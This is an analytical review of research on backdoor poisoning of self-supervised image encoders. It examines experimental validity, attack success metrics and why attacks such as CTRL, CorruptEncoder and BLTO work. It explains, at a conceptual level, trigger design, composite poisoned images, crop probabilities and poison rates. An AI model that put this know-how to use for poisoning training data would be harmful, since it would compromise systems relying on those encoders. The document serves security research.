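# Experimental validity of laboratory studies of self-supervised encoder poisoning

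## Poisoned image encoders and the standard laboratory setup

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which other models use. A hospital that wants to sort ultrasound scans, or a laboratory that wants a robot arm to see, can download an encoder that somebody else trained, run its own images through it and train a small model on the features. Developers commonly train such encoders by self-supervised learning. They gather a very large number of images, often from the public web, and train the network on a task made from the images themselves, so nobody has to label the images or even look at them. A person who gets altered images into the collection may be able to change what the encoder learns, and researchers call this poisoning.

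Most of the research on encoder poisoning concerns backdoors. An encoder with a backdoor works normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains a pattern chosen by the attacker (the trigger), a classifier built on the encoder tends to assign the image to the attacker's chosen class (the target class). Since 2021, researchers have published a series of such attacks, several with success rates above 90%. Almost all of the evidence comes from one small experimental setup, while the encoders in wide use today were trained with thousands of times more computing. The experimental validity of these studies depends on how far their results hold outside that setup.

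### From two views to a class prediction

Most of the poisoning studies attack contrastive learning, a name that broadly covers any self-supervised training that gives two altered copies of one image similar features. Each training step makes two views of an image, each cropped at random and changed in colour or sharpness. One view of a goose photograph may show the head, and the other a wing and some water. The encoder turns both views into features, and training adjusts its weights to make the two sets of features more similar. After many images, the encoder gives similar features to goose heads, goose wings and water, although the word "goose" appears nowhere in the training data.

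Closeness alone has a trivial solution, since an encoder that gives every image the same features makes all views agree perfectly. SimCLR and MoCo v2, two widely used methods, rule this out by also pushing apart the features of different images. For one image, training tries to make the following quantity small:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/\tau)+\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_k)/\tau)}$$

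z₁ and z₂ come from the two views, each z_k comes from some other image, sim is a measure of similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The quantity is small when z₁ is much more similar to z₂ than to any z_k. BYOL and SimSiam, two other common methods, don't use the other images. Instead, one branch of the network predicts the output of the other, and corrections flow only through the predicting branch, which in practice keeps the features from collapsing to a single point.

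To turn an encoder's features into predictions, researchers usually fit a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled images while the encoder's weights stay fixed. ResNet-18, the usual encoder in these studies, is a small convolutional network with about 11 million parameters that produces 512 features per image. For each class, the probe multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and then picks the class with the highest total. With 100 classes, the probe has 51,300 parameters, so it can do little more than use distinctions that the encoder has already made. This appeals to researchers who study backdoors because, if the labeled images are clean, the trigger plays no part in training the probe, and any effect it has in shifting predictions towards the target class must come through the encoder.

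### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

A backdoor should activate on any image with the trigger, including images the attacker has never seen. Other attacks target particular images. In PoisonedEncoder, an attack from 2022, the attacker picks specific test images in advance and tries to make the finished system put them in a chosen class, without using a trigger. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, ran PoisonedEncoder alongside five other attacks, scored all six as backdoors, and found it no better than chance. That is a fair finding about PoisonedEncoder as a backdoor, but weak evidence about whether it can make a system put preselected images in the attacker's chosen class.

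Poisoning can also aim to make the encoder worse overall, lowering accuracy on ordinary images of every class. One experiment falls between this and a backdoor with a target class. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, put triggers on a random 5% of their training images, with no target class. Compared with a clean encoder, the poisoned one barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images (50.3% to 49.4%) but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.7% on test images with the trigger. The main evidence in the field comes from backdoors with a target class, which are also the main subject here.

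### The standard experiment

The same paper by Saha and colleagues, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022, set the pattern for most later work. They used ImageNet-100, which contains about 127,000 training images and 5,000 test images from 100 ImageNet classes.

1. The researchers choose a target class, such as Rottweiler, and a trigger, in their case a small coloured square.
2. They add the trigger to some of the training images of that class. Saha and colleagues altered half of them, about 650 pictures, which gives a poison rate (the altered share of the whole training set) of 0.5%.
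3. They pretrain an encoder on the full set without labels, and a second encoder on the same set without the poison.
4. They fix each encoder's weights and fit a linear probe on clean labeled images. Saha and colleagues used 1% or 10% of the labels and kept the poisoned pictures out of this step. At 1%, the probe sees about 13 labeled images per class.
5. They run the test images through each system twice, once as they are and once with the trigger added.

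The last step measures clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on images without the trigger, and uses images with the trigger to test whether the backdoor works. Clean accuracy should be about the same for both encoders, since a backdoor that ruins the encoder would be easy to notice.

Many groups use CIFAR-10 instead. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels. The May 2026 comparison by Dai and colleagues is typical. It used a ResNet-18 with "truck" as the target class, a 1% poison rate and 600 epochs (passes over the training set).

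Poison rates of 0.5% or 1% are small shares of the whole dataset but much larger shares of the target class. If an attacker poisons 0.5% of ImageNet-100 using only Rottweiler images, half of the Rottweiler images are altered. On CIFAR-10, a 1% rate is 500 images, which is a tenth of the truck images if trucks are the target class.

### Attack success rate and chance

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class. Images that already belong to the target class are normally left out, because assigning a Rottweiler to "Rottweiler" proves nothing. Some papers, including the one by Saha and colleagues, give a count of false positives (FP) instead, meaning the number of non-target test images that end up in the target class. The two are easy to convert:

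ASR = FP on images with the trigger ÷ number of non-target test images

ImageNet-100 has 50 test images per class, so 4,950 of its 5,000 test images lie outside the target class, and 495 false positives give an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%. That is about ten times the rate expected from random guessing among 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, random guessing would also give an ASR of about 10%, so the same result would show no effect of the attack.

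Random guessing is a rough baseline, however, because even an encoder without a backdoor does better than guess. A better baseline is the number of triggered images that a clean encoder puts in the target class. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, clean MoCo v2 encoders put an average of 23 there, about 0.5%, which is below chance. Ordinary mistakes would produce roughly the same number. A classifier that is right 47% of the time makes some 2,600 errors on 4,950 images, or about 26 for each of the 99 wrong classes if they are spread evenly.

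On CIFAR-10, the choice of images to count makes a larger difference. A classifier with 80% accuracy that ignores the trigger will misclassify about 2% of the non-target images as the target class. If a study also counts the test images that belong to that class, the figure rises to 10%. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, failed attacks have success rates of around 10% on encoders with about 80% clean accuracy, which would fit a count that includes the target-class images. Readers need to know which images were counted to interpret a 10% success rate in a CIFAR-10 paper.

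### Why the setup is so small

Saha and colleagues said they chose ResNet-18 and ImageNet-100 because the pair allowed a broad study within their computing limits. They added that many research groups lack the hardware to train self-supervised encoders to a reasonable accuracy. One MoCo v2 run of 200 epochs took them about 12 hours on two consumer graphics cards (RTX 2080 Ti), and BYOL needed four cards for the same time. Ten target classes with three contrastive methods therefore took about 960 GPU-hours, or forty days on a single card, not counting the clean encoders trained for comparison.

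Using small encoders is a sensible compromise because poisoning research needs many complete pretraining runs. Each new target class, trigger or poison rate requires training again from a randomly initialized encoder. With a fixed budget, a group can train one large encoder or dozens of small ones, and only the second option lets it measure how much results vary. Later groups also had reason to keep the setup so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. As a result, the evidence is concentrated on this setup, even though the encoders people use have since changed.

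### Encoders in current use

DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, took far more computation to train than the encoders in the standard experiment. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers used automatic methods to select about 1.7 billion training images from about 17 billion public Instagram images. The preprint (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 61,440 GPU-hours for the main pretraining run on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip much faster than a consumer card, and about 9 million GPU-hours for the whole project. A MoCo v2 run in the standard experiment takes 24 GPU-hours. Repeating step 3 at DINOv3's size, with one clean and one poisoned encoder, would take more than 120,000 GPU-hours.

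Newer encoders have not shrunk the gap much. The encoder in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) learned from 2 billion web images by reconstructing hidden parts of them, with results comparable to DINOv3's or better. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained LingBot-Vision, which has about a billion parameters and beats the largest DINOv3 on a standard test of depth estimation. V-JEPA 2.1 (March 2026) learned from both images and videos. DINOv3 remains a standard choice. *HIVE-Bench* (November 2026), a comparison of encoders for robot control, includes it in its default set along with LingBot-Vision and V-JEPA 2.1, but not the pixel-reconstruction model. *HIVE-Bench* also reports that LingBot-Vision was trained on 161 million images selected from about 2 billion.

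| Setting | Parameters of the trained encoder | Training images | Images needed for a 0.5% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard setup | 11 million | 50,000 | 250 |
| ImageNet-100, standard setup | 11 million | 127,000 | about 650 |
| LingBot-Vision | 1.1 billion | 161 million | about 800,000 |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | 1.7 billion | about 8.4 million |

DINOv3 and the standard experiment differ in how often the encoder processes each image, as well as in size. The main DINOv3 run lasted a million steps with 4,096 images each, or about 4.1 billion image presentations, so the encoder processed each image two to three times on average. A ResNet-18 in the standard experiment processes every poisoned image 200 or 600 times. A tenth of DINOv3's steps, however, used only the 1.28 million images of the original ImageNet training set, or about 320 presentations per image. That collection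 is fixed, so an attacker who posts pictures online cannot add to it.

DINOv3's training task partly overlaps with the laboratory one. It takes ten crops of each image and trains the encoder to give them matching outputs, which is contrastive learning in the broad sense. A second objective hides patches of the image and trains the encoder to predict their features. Whatever makes a backdoor form in a two-view method could therefore also operate in DINOv3, in a weaker or altered form.

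Most users also never use the 6.7-billion-parameter network. They download smaller encoders that Meta trained to imitate it, a process called distillation. *UltraBench 2* (2026), which compares encoders on ultrasound images, tested four of these, with 86 million to 307 million parameters. The smallest is about eight times the size of a ResNet-18, so the laboratory encoder is closer in size to the encoders people use than the 6.7-billion figure suggests. However, a backdoor would have to survive distillation, which the standard experiment does not include. Saha and colleagues tested distillation as a defence and found that using clean images cut the average false positives from 1,683 to 38. The result could be quite different if the images used for distillation were also poisoned.

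### Cause, metric and transfer

A reported success rate supports a claim about real encoders only if the poison caused the effect, the metric measures the claimed harm, and the result carries over to other settings. Any of these conditions can fail even when the others hold.

The clean encoder in step 3 is a control for the effects of the trigger itself. A coloured square covers part of the picture and lowers accuracy somewhat even without poisoning, and some patterns may happen to resemble the target class. Only the difference between the poisoned and clean encoders, both tested with the same trigger, can be attributed to the poison. Chance is harder to rule out. The ten MoCo v2 experiments of Saha and colleagues gave between 96 and 1,480 false positives, but each used a different target class and trigger. The spread could come from the class, the trigger or the random start of the pretraining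 run, and separating them requires repeated runs in which only the random seed changes.

Saha and colleagues were concerned about harms such as a self-driving car missing a pedestrian, but the experiment measures how a linear probe sorts photographs into the same classes that the pretraining images came from. This is partly realistic, since Meta designed DINOv3 for use with its weights fixed. But many people use such encoders to estimate depth or outline objects, where there is no target class. The attack success rate (ASR) can also miss damage. When Saha and colleagues targeted "Rottweiler" among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, many triggered images were classified as other dog breeds, such as Doberman, which ASR doesn't count.

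Whether results carry over depends partly on whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or a certain number of images, which the small setup cannot show. Saha and colleagues suggested that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough with a much larger dataset. If the share matters instead, 0.5% of DINOv3's training set is 8.4 million images, about 13,000 times as many as they planted. One person could plant a few hundred images in a weekend, but planting millions would be a major operation, so the practical threat depends heavily on which requirement holds.

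Recent papers disagree even about transfer between small settings. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), a short review, states that these backdoors can transfer across tasks, architectures and datasets. Dai and colleagues, who retrained encoders under six attacks, report that the attacks adapted poorly to new datasets and had limited portability between training methods, although two held up much better than the rest. Their paper deserves more weight because it presents new experiments under common conditions, but those experiments again used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

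## Why the attacks work: theory and controlled tests

The disagreement about transfer would be easier to settle if researchers knew why these backdoors form, because they could use a well-tested mechanism to predict which other encoders are at risk. Backdoors in supervised learning are simple to explain because the attacker puts a false label on images with a trigger, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that label. Self-supervised training has no labels, so the attacker has to choose images that lead training to give triggered images features close to those of the target class. Researchers have found several ways to do this.

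### How each attack ties a trigger to a class

Saha and colleagues pasted a coloured square onto images of only one class, an attack that later papers call SSL-Backdoor. They suggest that the encoder learns the square as part of the class's context, much as it might learn that geese come with water. Unlike geese and water, the square hardly changes from picture to picture, so detecting it is an easy way to match two views. At test time, the encoder's response to the square can outweigh its response to everything else in the picture.

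A random crop can miss a small square trigger. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, replaced the square with a faint repeating pattern over the whole image, so that almost any crop contains some of it. Like SSL-Backdoor, their attack, CTRL, alters only images of the target class, and both views of a poisoned image normally contain the trigger along with part of the object.

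Composite attacks instead put the trigger and an object from the target class in separate areas of each poisoned image. The attacker hopes that one random crop will contain the trigger and the other the object, so that training makes their features similar. PoisonedEncoder used composites to get preselected test images classified into a target class. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to backdoors in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, puts a trigger and a cut-out object on an unrelated background.

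Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, put the trigger on an unrelated photograph, of a panda for example, and join that to a photograph of the target class. At test time the trigger will appear on all sorts of images, so the encoder also has to learn to disregard the panda. They describe this as two goals. If u is the feature vector of the target photograph and v that of the triggered panda, then v has a part of size a along u and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it, and

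$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

Training can raise this similarity by increasing a or by shrinking v⊥, but these describe the same change because only the ratio of the two affects the result. The practical difference from CorruptEncoder is that the trigger appears on distracting content during training, as it will at test time.

In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an optimizer to find the trigger. Their attack, BLTO, alternates between training a stand-in encoder on poisoned data and adjusting a trigger-making network so that triggered images end up close to the target class in the stand-in's features. They argue that contrastive training ties the trigger to the target class when it matches views of an image, but loosens that tie when it pushes different images apart, including the poisoned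 ones. In their SimCLR runs, BLTO's poisoned images stayed more tightly grouped than those of SSL-Backdoor or CTRL.

BLTO may succeed partly for reasons unrelated to poisoning. When the target class was "nautilus", for example, the optimized trigger contained tentacle-like shapes. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's triggers sent 80% to 90% of images to the target class even when the encoder was clean. Because these triggers can work without a backdoor, BLTO's high scores on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence about how poisoning works.

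### The mixing argument for CTRL

The CTRL paper contains a short derivation of why matching views should create a backdoor. Let f be the encoder, x an image of the target class and r the trigger. Li and colleagues assume that adding the trigger mixes the features in fixed proportions:

$$f(x\oplus r)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the mixture. Training compares two views of the poisoned image. Let P be the similarity between the picture's features in one view and in the other, and T the same for the trigger. Let C be the sum of the two mixed similarities, each between the picture in one view and the trigger in the other. The similarity of the two views is then

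$$(1-\alpha)^2 P+\alpha^2 T+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,C$$

The first two terms compare the picture with itself and the trigger with itself. The last one, the cross term, compares the picture with the trigger. Training increases the whole sum, so it should also increase the cross term and pull the trigger's features towards the target class.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper turns this into a bound, with three further assumptions. Two views of a poisoned image have a similarity of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. Augmentation leaves the trigger's features unchanged. Images from different classes have features at right angles on average, so their expected similarity is zero. Since neither self-comparison can exceed 1, the cross term has to supply the rest of the required similarity, which gives

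$$f(x)^\top f(r)\ge 1-\frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now add the trigger to x̃, an image from another class. Its own content contributes nothing on average, and the trigger contributes α times its similarity to the target class:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}\oplus r)^\top f(x)\right]\ge \alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.04 at α = 0.1, peaks at 0.55 near α = 0.78 and drops below zero at about 0.95. This suggests that a faint trigger has little effect, while a very strong one obscures the class features it must become associated with. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls, but the researchers also tested the pattern on CIFAR-10. They added triggers to 1,000 images, found each image's 100 nearest clean neighbours in the encoder's feature space, and counted how many belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the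 trigger, the share rose to 100% and then fell back to zero. The attack success rate (ASR) also rose and fell, but at slightly higher trigger strengths. A supervised backdoor with the same kind of trigger kept working at high strengths.

The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, because the proof has a gap. The derivation starts from cosine similarity, which in effect rescales every feature vector to length one, but the mixing formula leaves out this rescaling. Suppose α = 0.5 and the trigger's features are at right angles to those of the class. Under the mixing formula, two identical views have a similarity of only 0.5, so reaching the required 1 − ε forces the trigger's features and the class's features together. With rescaling, the same two views have a similarity of 1, although the trigger still has no connection to the class. Matching views therefore doesn't necessarily link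 the trigger to the class, even if it often does so in practice.

The theorem might describe what a backdoored encoder looks like, but it doesn't show how much poison is needed to make one, because the bound contains no poison rate. Taken literally, the bound would hold for one poisoned image as well as for 500. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments with SimCLR, however, raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% added about 61 percentage points to the ASR.

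### How often two crops separate object and trigger

For CorruptEncoder, Zhang and colleagues analyzed the cropping and left the features aside. They asked how often a poisoned image yields the useful pair, in which one crop lies wholly inside the object and the other contains the whole trigger and none of the object. For square crops with side s, call the two probabilities p₁(s) and p₂(s). The overall probability is

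$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where S is the shorter side of the image. Each factor is a ratio of areas. A crop 100 pixels wide can take 100 × 100 positions inside an object 200 pixels wide, and 200 × 200 positions in an image 300 pixels wide, so p₁ is a quarter. The researchers then proved which placements of object and trigger make p largest, and found the best image proportions numerically.

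Even with the best layout, the formula gives a probability of only about 2% for a square object five times as wide as the trigger, or 4% if either crop may contain the trigger. Over 200 epochs, each poisoned image would supply about nine useful pairs. The attack therefore relies on the many repetitions that the standard setup provides.

As the analysis predicted, the ASR peaked at the image proportions where the calculated p was highest, and the recommended trigger position worked better than random ones. When the researchers drew the second crop from a region only 20% larger than the first, so that both crops usually caught the same content, the ASR fell from 89.9% to 0.9%. With a region 50% larger, it was 84.1%. Clean accuracy fell by only about five points in the 20% condition, so a generally bad encoder can't explain the drop in ASR. This is strong evidence that CorruptEncoder depends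 on the two crops capturing different content.

The probabilities are less realistic. The formula treats every crop size from zero upwards as equally likely, but the crops in the CTRL experiments covered between 20% and 100% of the image. It also leaves out colour changes and blur. The layout that maximizes p under these simplifications may still work well in practice, but the 2% is only a rough guide.

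| Assumption | Argument | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and picture mix in fixed proportions | CTRL | An architecture that combines them in a less linear way |
| Augmentation leaves the trigger's features unchanged | CTRL | Blur or other changes that remove the pattern |
| Different classes have unrelated features on average | CTRL | An objective that doesn't spread images apart |
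| Training gives two views similar features | CTRL and CorruptEncoder | An objective without view matching |
| Crops have uniformly random sizes and independent positions | CorruptEncoder | A minimum crop size, or crops taken close together |

### What the two views must share

An experiment by Saha and colleagues seems at first to contradict the account of composite attacks. They tested whether SSL-Backdoor works because the trigger sometimes appears in only one of the two views. With MoCo v2, they made one view from the poisoned image and the other from the clean original, so that the trigger could never appear in both. False positives (FP) fell from 461 (an ASR of 9.3%) to 52 (1.1%), compared with 23 for a clean encoder.

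The researchers also tried restoring some exposure to the trigger in both views by adding it to images from random classes. FP stayed low, at 47. This suggests that familiarity with the trigger is not enough for the attack to work, but the test did not isolate familiarity, because the encoder could also learn from the extra images that the trigger can occur with any class.

Confining the trigger to one view nearly disabled SSL-Backdoor, yet composite attacks depend on that arrangement. The difference is probably due to what else the two views contain. In the test by Saha and colleagues, both views came from the same photograph. If it showed a goose, the encoder could match the views by the goose and did best to ignore a trigger square that appeared in only one of them. In a successful composite, one view has the trigger on unrelated content and the other has the object. The views have little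 in common, so the encoder can match them only by giving the trigger features like those of the object.

Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction in terms of information. They argue that if both views contain parts of both trigger and target, training can use this shared content to match the views without learning the link that the attacker wants. They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing this explanation. They controlled training and directly paired unrelated images containing the trigger with clean images of the target class. The trigger was again in only one view, but the two views now came from different photographs. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the ASR was 97.3%.

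The contrast between 1.1% and 97.3% fits the explanation well, but the two experiments differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues trained longer and inserted the harmful pairs directly, so their encoder probably saw many more of them than random cropping would have produced. A cleaner test would keep the number of pairs constant and vary only how much of the object both views contain.

The results are also evidence against a single explanation for all these attacks. The one-view test makes it unlikely that SSL-Backdoor relies on the trigger and target appearing in separate views, although Chen and colleagues describe it and other earlier attacks that way. A cropping change that stops composite attacks may not stop a patch or faint pattern that appears in both views.

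### Learning the backdoor and the normal task together

If the trigger becomes attached to real class features, an encoder should learn the two together. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing supervised and contrastive backdoors in ResNet-18 encoders. The paper comes from largely the same group as CTRL, and most of its contrastive experiments use a CTRL-type trigger.

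In supervised training with that trigger, the network learned to link the trigger to its label long before it learned the ordinary classes, and the error on poisoned images dropped almost to zero within a few epochs. In contrastive training, the error on poisoned and clean images fell at about the same pace. The researchers then cut a SimCLR encoder at different depths and trained a classifier on each version. Clean accuracy and ASR rose together, from 64.5% and 15.2% at the shallowest cut to 83.1% and 86.4% at the deepest. The backdoor seems to depend on the later layers, where the encoder also forms its most useful class features.

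Their measurements of trigger strength support the same conclusion. A supervised backdoor worked best when the trigger replaced nearly all the information about the original picture, while a contrastive one worked best when some of that information survived. The pattern also held for square patches. With SimCLR, the ASR was 57.0% for a patch 5 pixels wide but 0.1% for one 10 pixels wide. With MoCo, it rose from 45.6% at 5 pixels to 64.3% at 10 pixels and fell only at larger sizes.

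The paper describes the backdoor task and the normal task as deeply intertwined. The encoder learned both at the same time and in overlapping features, which explains why some defences built for supervised learning fail. One of them looks for images that the network learns unusually fast. When it flagged 1% of the training set, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training. The two tasks were still separable to some extent. Triggered images formed an unusually dense cluster in the encoder's representations, and a filter that searched for dense clusters found 96.6% of the poisoned images while wrongly flagging about 10% of the clean ones. Removing certain channels from the network cut the attack success rate to 14.3% and left clean accuracy at 80.4%.

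### Predictions for other encoders

The crop analysis gives the clearest prediction. Its formula depends on image sizes and crop positions but not on the network, so a vision transformer trained to match random crops should face the same kind of harmful pairs as a ResNet-18. The formula does not predict whether the transformer would learn from those pairs as readily. Li and colleagues (2023) checked their main findings on three other architectures, but all were convolutional.

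Current training methods could change the number of useful pairs in either direction. DINOv3 processed each image only two or three times on average, but took ten crops each time, which form 45 possible pairs. If every pair counted and had the same 4% chance as before, a poisoned image would supply about four to six useful pairs over the whole run, compared with nine in the standard experiment. Real crop sizes and matching rules would change these figures considerably. Still, the small number of repetitions doesn't by itself make a composite attack implausible.

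Neither derivation covers training objectives without view matching, so neither predicts that such objectives are safe. Saha and colleagues expected these methods to resist the attack, and the masked autoencoder they tested largely did, though they suggested that fine-tuning the whole network might also explain the result. These methods could still plausibly learn a backdoor. If a trigger appears only with geese, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture could learn to treat a visible trigger as a clue that the hidden parts show a goose. Neither the cross term nor the crop probability indicates whether that effect would be strong.

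The best patch size differed between SimCLR and MoCo even with the same small network, so a trigger tuned for one encoder may fail on another because it is too weak or too strong. A failed attack at a single trigger setting is therefore poor evidence that a new architecture resists poisoning. Researchers would need to vary the trigger strength, retraining the encoder each time they change the poisoned images.

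Neither derivation includes the size of the encoder or the dataset. The crop formula gives the number of useful pairs per poisoned image, but not how many pairs an encoder needs or whether that number grows as clean images are added. It therefore can't show whether an attacker needs a few hundred images or a fixed share of the data. Testing this requires experiments that enlarge the clean dataset while holding constant the number of poisoned images and how often the encoder processes them.

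## The original results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

Researchers can explain in theory how a trigger becomes tied to a class, but they need experiments to measure how strong the tie is. The first results for each attack came from the researchers who introduced it, and nearly all of these results are on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

Most earlier poisoning attacks assumed an attacker who can recognize images of the target class. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*. Their attacker uses an existing encoder to find a group of images with similar features and adds the trigger to those images, hoping that most of them belong to one class. They tried choosing the group with a standard clustering algorithm and with contrastive selection, which looks for an image whose nearest neighbours are much more similar to it than the images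 just beyond them.

The table lists the success rates each group reported for its own attack in its default setup. Where a group tried several training methods, the table gives a range. These methods include MSF, which extends BYOL by also matching an image to its nearest neighbours, and Barlow Twins, another two-view method. A dash marks a detail missing from the paper's main text.

| Attack | Dataset | Image size | Poison rate | Epochs | Runs | Attack success rate (ASR) |
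|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor (Saha and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | – | 0.5% | 200 | 1 for each of 10 class and trigger pairs | 9.3% MoCo v2, 29.1% BYOL, 16.8% MSF (averages) |
| CTRL (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 1% | 500 | – | 61.9–85.3% |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 64×64 | 1% | 500 | – | 20.4–39.2% |
| CorruptEncoder (Zhang and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | – | 0.5% | 200 | 3 | 96.2% (MoCo v2) |
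| BLTO (Sun and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 1% | – | – | 84.6–94.8% |
| BLTO | ImageNet-100, ResNet-34 | – | 1% | – | – | 96.5–99.8% |
| Noisy Alignment (Chen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 0.5% stated, probably 5% | – | – | 72.6–85.6% |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | – | 0.5% | – | – | 64.8–97.1% |
| No-label, contrastive selection (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 6% | 500 | – | 41.4–88.2% |
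| No-label, contrastive selection | ImageNet-100 | – | 0.6% | 300 | – | 50.4–74.5% |

Nearly every row shows that an attack can work, because the reported rates are too far above those of clean encoders to be due to chance. The exception is BLTO on CIFAR-10, whose triggers also fooled clean encoders when Chen and colleagues tried them.

One controlled success is enough to show that an attack can work. Estimating how often it works elsewhere requires a sample of classes, triggers, training runs and encoders, and most of these papers use very small samples. Sun and colleagues used one target class per dataset, "truck" on CIFAR-10 and "nautilus" on ImageNet-100. Saha and colleagues, whose success rates are among the lowest in the table, sampled more carefully than most, picking ten classes and ten triggers at random. Their averages therefore give some indication of how the attack performs on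 a typical class, at least for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100.

### Variation between classes, triggers and runs

With a probe trained on 1% of the labels, Saha and colleagues counted an average of 461 false positives (FP) for MoCo v2, 1,442 for BYOL and 830 for MSF, out of 4,950 possible. Individual results varied widely around these averages. MoCo v2 ranged from 96 for pickup trucks (an ASR of 1.9%) to 1,480 for tabby cats (29.9%), BYOL from 289 for vacuum cleaners (5.8%) to 3,682 for gas masks (74.4%), and MSF from 14 for Rottweilers (0.3%) to 2,520 for ambulances (50.9%). Without the tabby cats, the MoCo v2 average would drop to 348.

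Each class had its own trigger, and each class-trigger pair had only one pretraining run per method, so no statistical analysis of the ten results can separate the effects of class, trigger and chance. Additional runs with the cats' trigger on pickup trucks would help to separate class from trigger, and repeating one pair with new random seeds would show how much its result varies by chance. At 24 GPU-hours per MoCo v2 run, five repeats of one pair would take 120 GPU-hours. Testing every combination of the ten classes and ten triggers, with three seeds each, would take 7,200 GPU-hours.

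The same pairs of target class and trigger did not do well with all three training methods, as they should have if some classes or triggers were simply easier. Gas masks were the best target for BYOL but the eighth best for MoCo v2, and ambulances were the best for MSF but the ninth best for MoCo v2. When the ten pairs are ranked by false positives, the correlation is 0.26 between MoCo v2 and BYOL, 0.08 between BYOL and MSF, and −0.35 between MoCo v2 and MSF. With only ten pairs, none of these is distinguishable from zero. Either the best target depends on the training method or chance accounts for much of the variation between pairs.

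BYOL produced more false positives than MoCo v2 for all ten pairs, which would happen about once in a thousand times if each method were equally likely to produce more. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be the result of one unusual class or one lucky run. It may not come from the training objective, though, because the two methods also differed in optimizer, batch size and how the researchers trained the probe.

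Another group, Li and colleagues, seems to have accidentally measured how much the ASR varies by chance. They compared three ways of choosing which target-class images to poison with CTRL: at random, near the centre of the class in feature space, or spread across it. One of their datasets was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. A 1% poison rate requires 500 images, which is the entire target class, so all three methods should have selected the same ones. Yet the ASR ranged from 54.6% to 78.1% with SimCLR, from 42.3% to 64.7% with BYOL, and from 53.9% to 83.9% with SimSiam.

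The researchers attribute these differences to the complex distribution of classes in CIFAR-100. But unless they chose from a different pool of images or poisoned fewer than 500, only the randomness in training and evaluation could have varied. Differences of 20 to 30 percentage points between single runs would then be normal for this attack. The same paper also reports both 36% and 67.3% for what appears to be one setting (CIFAR-10 and SimCLR, with a trigger of the same strength in training and testing). Either an unreported difference in setup or chance variation of this size could explain that gap.

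A smaller comparison by Wang and colleagues keeps the trigger, poison rate and training method constant. As a benchmark for their no-label attacks, they poisoned images from a single known class in each run. On ImageNet-100 with SimCLR, the ASR was 53.5% for one target class and 75.0% for another. The trigger can't explain this difference, though chance might.

A poison can have an effect even when the false-positive count is low. In the MSF run with Rottweilers, the poisoned encoder put 14 triggered images in the target class, about the same as the clean encoder's 15. But its accuracy on triggered images was 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for the clean encoder. This amounts to about 750 extra errors on 5,000 images, nearly all of them in classes other than the target. The tabby cat run shows the same pattern, with 35 false positives and a drop in accuracy of almost 16 points. In both runs, the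 trigger made the classifier less accurate without moving images into the target class. A probe with ten times as many labels produced several times more false positives in both cases.

### How success changes with the poison rate

Saha and colleagues repeated the MoCo v2 experiments at poison rates from 0.05% to 1%. At 1%, the attack produced an average of 1,683 false positives, an ASR of 34.0%. Halving the rate to 0.5% cut the average by almost three quarters, to 461, an ASR of 9.3%. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the poisoned encoder was almost indistinguishable from a clean one.

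The curve doesn't isolate the effect of adding more poison, because the share of the target class changes at the same time. If all the poisoned images come from one class and the classes are equally large, then

$$\text{poisoned share of the class}=\text{poison rate}\times\text{number of classes}$$

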